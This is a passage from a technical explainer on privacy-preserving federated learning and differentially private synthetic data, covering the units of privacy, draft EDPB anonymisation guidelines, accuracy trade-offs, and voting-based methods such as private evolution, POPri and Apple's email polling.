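Hiding a household barely reduces the accuracy of a single count, though it affects a full synthetic dataset more. The hospital could even hide the care home and still publish a usable figure. But it has to know in advance which patients belong together. Addresses help identify these groups for infections, but not for inherited diseases, because relatives may live anywhere and may not know of one another. When a disease spreads through a whole town, there is no natural group to hide.

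### When the client is one person

The two sides agree on one case. Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for federated learning in which a client's data describe only one or a few people. His example is a smartphone that holds its owner's health measurements over time, so a property of that dataset is a property of the owner.

Suppose a phone holds 300 blood-sugar readings, 180 of them too high. Record-level DP would protect each reading but barely change the count, so anyone could still see that the owner probably has diabetes. Synthetic readings with the same distribution would reveal this too, even if none matched a real one. The smoking argument does not apply here, because the conclusion comes almost entirely from the owner's own data and could not be drawn without them.

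Client-level DP is the appropriate guarantee here, and the noise it requires has little effect on a total from thousands of phones. The noise would have a much larger effect on a synthetic dataset sent by a single phone, so the method has to combine the phones' contributions before anyone sees them.

Learning about an institution can also come close to learning about an individual. If a clinic has only one surgeon, its complication rate is a fact about her, even though every record in the dataset describes a patient. Client-level DP would protect her as well, but in a project with ten clinics it would add too much noise for the results to be useful.

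### The position of European data protection authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on the boundary between the two. Under *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous if they do not relate to a natural person, or if the person they relate to is neither identified nor identifiable. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

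Parts of the draft support the smoking argument. The EDPB accepts that researchers often want an anonymous dataset so they can learn about the people in it while keeping their identities private. The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. A hospital-wide share of 30% would probably count as anonymous on its own, since it does not pick out any patient.

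However, the EDPB also says that aggregate data may relate to an individual if some technique can extract information about that person from the data, as Annamalai and colleagues' attack did with a table's statistics. Information about an object or an organisation may also relate to a person if someone uses it to evaluate or influence that person. For example, the EDPB says a car's service record could reveal how productive the mechanic is. The same reasoning seems to cover the single surgeon's complication rate.

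The draft sets three criteria for anonymity: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. A 2014 opinion described inference as deducing the value of one attribute from others with significant probability. Read literally, that could cover any good statistical model, including one that predicts disease from smoking. In the summary of the new draft, the question is whether a technique gives an answer precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently. On that wording, the finding that all 40 care home patients have the disease looks much more like a problem than the hospital's overall rate of 30%.

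Two EDPB positions also affect the choice of privacy unit. The EDPB uses "record" to mean all the values known to relate to the same individual, so the phone's 300 readings would be one record by its definition but 300 under record-level DP. It also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so an average attack score near chance is not enough if the 97-year-old transplant patient remains recognisable.

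Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, and whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on its means of identifying patients. If the recipient works on the hospital's behalf, the data are judged from the hospital's perspective instead. A server that runs the training for our ten hospitals could therefore be treated more strictly than an independent laboratory with the same synthetic data. The status of the data can also change if they are passed to a recipient who may be able to identify someone. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

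The privacy lawyer Chatzitheodorou (2026) notes in *It's all 'relative'* that even if a patient's relatives cannot access a genetic dataset, someone could still use the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, recommend that developers consider using synthetic data instead of personal data before collecting anything, and replace some or all of the real data afterwards where feasible. The aim is data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than necessary, and the recommendation does not imply that every synthetic dataset is anonymous. In April 2026, the European research project SYNTHIA still described the legal status of synthetic data as a grey zone in *Navigating the Grey Zone*. The definition of personal data may also change. The law firm SKW Schwarz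 (2026) noted in July that EU negotiations over the Digital Omnibus package had touched on it.

None of this protects the hospital's own secrets. The GDPR protects natural persons, so the number of cases does not become personal data just because the hospital wants to hide it. If the number cannot be traced to any patient, the hospital has to protect it through contracts, through trade-secret law where it applies, or by not sending it.

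## Whether the data stays useful at protective settings

In FedKT-CSD, lowering ε from the default of 10 to 1 cuts the largest share of patients an attacker can identify from 22% to 1.6%, at a 1% false-positive rate. That is barely more than the 1% expected from random guessing.

Hoefler and colleagues measured how much DP lowers accuracy on ImageNette, a set of about 9,500 photographs in ten classes. They trained a classifier only on the synthetic images and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy was about 62% at ε = 10, close to the roughly 65% possible without DP. At ε = 1 it was about 25%, and guessing would score 10%. Accuracy rose most steeply between ε = 3 and ε = 5.

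FedKT-CSD needs about eight times as much noise at ε = 1 as at ε = 10. For ImageNette, which has about 950 images per class, this raises the error in each number of a class's mean vector from about 0.07 to about 0.5, and these numbers are typically around 1. The error is inversely proportional to the size of the class. If our ten hospitals pooled their 6,000 affected patients at ε = 1, the error would be only about a quarter larger than ImageNette's at ε = 10. A large collaboration might therefore get strong protection and lose little accuracy, though scans may need more accurate statistics than photographs of everyday objects. For a disease with only 20 cases across all ten hospitals, the error in each number would be about 3 even at ε = 10, which is larger than the numbers themselves typically are.

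Describing each image in more detail requires more noise. When Hoefler and colleagues described each image with 512 numbers instead of 128, accuracy on ImageNette fell from 61% to 39%, because every extra number needs its own noise. With only 32 numbers, accuracy was 53%, because that was too few to capture enough of the image.

The case for accepting ε = 10 is that known attacks still fail at that setting. Hoefler and colleagues ran a membership attack on their method and got an AUC of 0.501, no better than guessing. That is reassuring for an ordinary patient, but an average over all images gives little evidence about the risk to the 97-year-old transplant patient.

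### Why splitting the data hurts

Hoefler and colleagues also compared their method with DP-LoRA, which uses DP-SGD to fine-tune an image generator already trained on public photographs. They ran DP-LoRA once on all the data in one place and once with the data split between 20 clients, each of which trained its own generator and shared its output. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic images at ε = 10.

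| Dataset | DP-LoRA, all data together | DP-LoRA, 20 clients | FedKT-CSD, 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (microscope images, 8 classes) | 80.1% | 19.8% | 74.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | 84.6% | 31.6% | 80.7% |
| ImageNette (photographs, 10 classes) | 58.4% | 22.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 35.2% | 9.2% | 29.3% |

DP-LoRA was the better method on three of the four datasets when one party held all the data, but it collapsed on all four when the data were split. BloodMNIST has about 12,000 images, so each of 20 clients has about 600. DP noise has to hide any one image, so it stays the same size as the dataset shrinks, while the signal from the other images gets weaker. If a client with 600 images trained for as many steps, with the same batch size, as someone with all 12,000, each image would appear in twenty times as many batches, and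 the client would need about twenty times as much noise to stay at ε = 10. Pooling the clients' synthetic images afterwards does not average this noise away, because each image carries the errors of the generator that made it.

FedKT-CSD avoids the problem because its statistics can be summed across clients. The total over 20 clients is the same as if one party held all the images, and it needs noise only once. But the comparison is uneven because the DP-LoRA clients add noise before sending anything, while FedKT-CSD relies on a trusted server that sees the exact totals. If each of the 20 clients added the full noise itself, the total would be about 4.5 times as noisy, roughly the noise level of the trusted-server version at ε = 2. ImageNette accuracy would probably be well below 62%.

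Hospitals can recover some accuracy by using the synthetic images only as a starting point. In another test, the server trained a model on them, and each client then adjusted the model's final layer on its own records without sending anything back. On CIFAR-100, where each client had only ten of the 100 classes, this reached 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for the best of eight methods that trained jointly for 50 rounds.

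### Letting clients vote

In another design, called private evolution, the server makes the candidates with a public generator, and the private records are used only to vote on them. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*.

1. A public image generator, which has never seen the private data, produces a first set of candidates.
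2. A public network turns every candidate and every private image into a vector. Each private image votes for the candidate whose vector is nearest to its own.
3. Gaussian noise goes onto each candidate's tally, and a threshold removes tallies that are probably only noise.
4. The algorithm draws winners at random, with chances in proportion to their noisy tallies.
5. The generator makes variations of the winners, and these become the candidates for the next round.

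Adding or removing one scan changes one tally by one, so the sensitivity is 1 however large the scan is. The algorithm runs separately for each class, and the guarantee also covers a record's label, which FedKT-CSD treats as public. T rounds with noise σ give the same privacy guarantee as a single release with noise σ/√T. Ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 need noise with a standard deviation of about 12 votes on each tally. With 6,000 affected patients across the ten hospitals and 100 candidates, the average candidate gets 60 votes and the popular ones stand out. With only our hospital's 600 affected patients, the average is 6 votes and the noise hides most of the differences.

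With ImageNet as the public data and CIFAR-10 as the private data, Lin and colleagues used private evolution to match the previous best method's image quality at ε = 0.67 instead of ε = 32. An ensemble of five classifiers trained on 50,000 of the synthetic images reached 84.8% accuracy. This is an easy test because CIFAR-10 images resemble ImageNet images. Lin and colleagues also ran a harder test on Camelyon17, a set of lymph node tissue images that may show breast cancer. Private evolution reached 80.3% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 91.1% for a generator fine-tuned on the private images with DP at the same ε. Random guessing scores 50%. Lin and colleagues conclude that training on the private data is still more promising when there is plenty of it and no similar public model exists. Like earlier work, they did not count the privacy lost in choosing settings.

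They also ran private evolution on 100 photographs of one of their cats, then on 100 of another, and the synthetic images reproduced each animal's main features. This shows that the method works, but also what record-level DP leaves exposed. If the 100 photographs had shown one patient, the output would have resembled that patient, just as the output of Hitaj and colleagues' attack resembled their victim.

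### What voting can miss

*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) explains why such a crude signal works. In the worst case, halving the error in matching data with 128 numbers per record takes about 2¹²⁸ times as many records. A good generator removes most of this difficulty because its variations differ in only a few ways. For text, the paper found that about 15 to 20 directions accounted for most of the variation in vectors of 768 numbers, and it proves an error bound that depends on the number of such directions rather than the length of the vector.

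Voting can also eliminate a minority, even without any noise. Suppose 70% of the affected patients have a common form of the disease and 30% a rarer one, and the server keeps three synthetic scans per round. It starts with the ideal mix, two of the common form and one of the rare, and makes two variations of each. The four common candidates split 70% of the votes, or 17.5% each, and the two rare ones split 30%, or 15% each. If the server keeps the three candidates with the most votes, all three show the common form. The rare form may then never return, because variations of a common scan may never look like a rare one.

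McMillan and colleagues propose choosing winners by position as well as votes, so that every sizeable cluster keeps a candidate nearby. On medical abstracts and Reddit posts, their version was competitive with earlier ones and covered more of the real data than the vote-ranking version at large ε. *PE-means* (2026) describes a similar remedy, which clusters the candidates and weights them by their noisy votes.

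Neither remedy helps if the generator cannot produce anything close to the private data. In one of McMillan and colleagues' examples, the generator varies its output in only one direction and the real record lies in another, so private evolution never reaches that record. A hospital with scans from an unusual machine could have this problem. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clients who write only in Spanish but have to choose among English texts, so their votes could reinforce a model that is no use to them.

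### Training the generator on the votes

Hou and colleagues' method, POPri, also learns from the candidates that lose. It is meant for text on many small devices and protects all the data each client holds.

1. The server gives a public language model, Llama-3-8B, 1,800 prompts and gets ten responses to each.
2. It sends the clients a vector for each of the 18,000 texts.
3. Each client scores every text by its average similarity to the client's own data. It scales the list of scores down to length 1 if it is longer, and adds a share of the noise.
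4. Secure aggregation gives the server only the noisy total score of each text.
5. For each prompt, the server pairs the response with the highest score, $y_w$, with the one ranked fifth, $y_r$, and trains the language model to prefer the first.

The training step uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log s\left(\tau\log\frac{\Psi(y_w\mid x)}{\Psi(y_r\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\Psi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\Psi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

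Here Ψ(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with text y, Ψ_ref is the original public model, and s is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the winning text becomes more probable relative to the losing text than it was under the original model, and τ controls how far the model may move from the original. The scores are averages instead of single votes because, with votes, all ten responses to a prompt often scored zero and the winner was chosen at random. Pairing the winner with the fifth-ranked response worked better than pairing it with the worst, which differed too much from the clients' data to be useful for training.

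After the last round, the server generates a million texts and trains a small model on them to predict the next word. On abstracts of biology papers, the small model scored 60.6% without private data and 72.2% when trained directly on the private data without DP. At ε = 1, POPri reached 68.6%, closing 68% of the gap between those scores by Hou and colleagues' figures. Private evolution closed about half of the gap, and the best DP federated learning method, which reached 61.8%, closed 10%.

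The 10% figure probably understates what DP federated learning can do. Hou and colleagues ran it for only 20 rounds, while systems for phones typically run at least 500. DP federated learning was also equally accurate at ε = 7 and ε = 1, although the noise was almost six times as large at ε = 1, so noise did not limit its accuracy. POPri's accuracy did not change with ε either, because 72,000 clients provided enough signal to overcome the noise at both settings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that POPri learns more in a fixed number of rounds than that it tolerates noise better. Hou and colleagues also chose which version of the generator to keep by comparing its output with real validation texts, which the ε does not cover.

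In the tests, each client was a single abstract or a single speech. The parliamentary dataset had 134,000 speeches by 1,930 people, an average of about 70 each. The guarantee at ε = 1 therefore covers one speech, and a frequent speaker has much weaker protection.

POPri would not work for our ten hospitals if the privacy guarantee must hide a whole hospital. Each hospital's 18,000 scores form a vector of length at most 1, so if the scores are similar in size, each is at most about 0.0075. A text's total score across the ten hospitals is then at most about 0.075, while the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 19.3. As with model updates and class statistics, hiding a whole client requires thousands of clients.

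### Apple's version

Apple uses the same idea to improve how its models write and summarise email, as MacRumors reported in *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (April 2025). The company generates many synthetic emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends their vectors to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy report of which is closest. Apple learns which synthetic emails devices choose most often, but not what any one device chose. It can then vary the most popular ones, for example by replacing tennis with football, and run another round.

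Only people who have opted in to sharing device analytics take part, and Apple's privacy notice dated 14 September 2026 keeps that condition. The emails stay on the device. Apple's description gives no ε and does not explain how the privacy loss adds up if the same device answers repeatedly. For a related feature that finds popular emoji requests, Apple says that hundreds of people have to use a term before the company can discover it. That suggests substantial noise, but an outsider cannot use it to calculate the limit on an attack.

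### Votes or noisy updates

The established alternative is to send noisy model updates under secure aggregation. The table compares what each design exposes and lists upload sizes from the published tests.

| Design | What the server receives | Numbers each client uploads | Unit of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedKT-CSD | Exact totals for each class, to which it adds noise | About 82,000, once, for ten classes | One record, within its class |
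| Private evolution, as first tested | Nothing from clients, since one party holds all the records and counts the votes | None | One record |
| POPri | The noisy total score of each text | 18,000 per round | One client |
| Apple's system | Noisy choices, of which Apple says it learns only totals | One choice per poll | Not stated |
| DP federated averaging | The noisy sum of the updates | 82 million per round | One client |

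At the same ε and δ and the same unit, DP gives the same guarantee for 82 million noisy numbers as for 18,000. The smaller upload matters if the noise or the secure aggregation fails, because an exact update can reveal a patient's whole record, while an exact vote reveals only which candidate was nearest. However, the server chooses the candidates, and if it includes two versions of Alice's record, one with the disease and one without, an exact vote would show which is correct. Shi and colleagues' server used the same method when it added a suspected record to the public dataset. Voting also takes several rounds, so the server can choose new candidates after seeing the results, which a single transfer would not allow.

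Under record-level privacy, neither design hides what clients' records have in common. In noisy voting, popular candidates win because they reflect the whole dataset, and Wang and colleagues used a counting attack to recover the share of women patients from text made this way.

When clients share model updates, the model learns directly from real records, so they don't depend on what images or text a public generator can produce. For a fixed task, DP training can also be far more accurate than using synthetic data. Lin and colleagues cite a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with DP that reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 84.8% from their synthetic images. That classifier was trained in one place, but hospitals could come close to its accuracy if secure aggregation summed their gradients at every step. Google has also used this approach to train language models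 for its phone keyboard, Gboard, with federated learning since 2017 and formal DP guarantees since 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

Training on phones is limited mainly by model size. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that production systems on phones reliably train only models of about 10 million parameters. In a voting design, the server can use a model of any size because the clients never train it. *PrE-Text* (2024), which brought private evolution to federated clients, adds that developers can watch the training and find mistakes without weakening the privacy guarantee. Hou and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds of client computing per round for POPri and 4.8 seconds for federated averaging. POPri shifts the work to the server,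 which needed nearly four hours of GPU time per round.

Google has combined the two approaches. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used public language models to write text resembling what people type on phones, then pretrained a keyboard model on it before federated learning with DP. Compared with pretraining on a standard public dataset, this improved next-word accuracy on real Gboard data by a relative 19.0% and 22.8%. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe further uses of the combination in Gboard. The ten hospitals could similarly pretrain on public or synthetic scans, then use their privacy budget for a short run of noisy updates from real ones.
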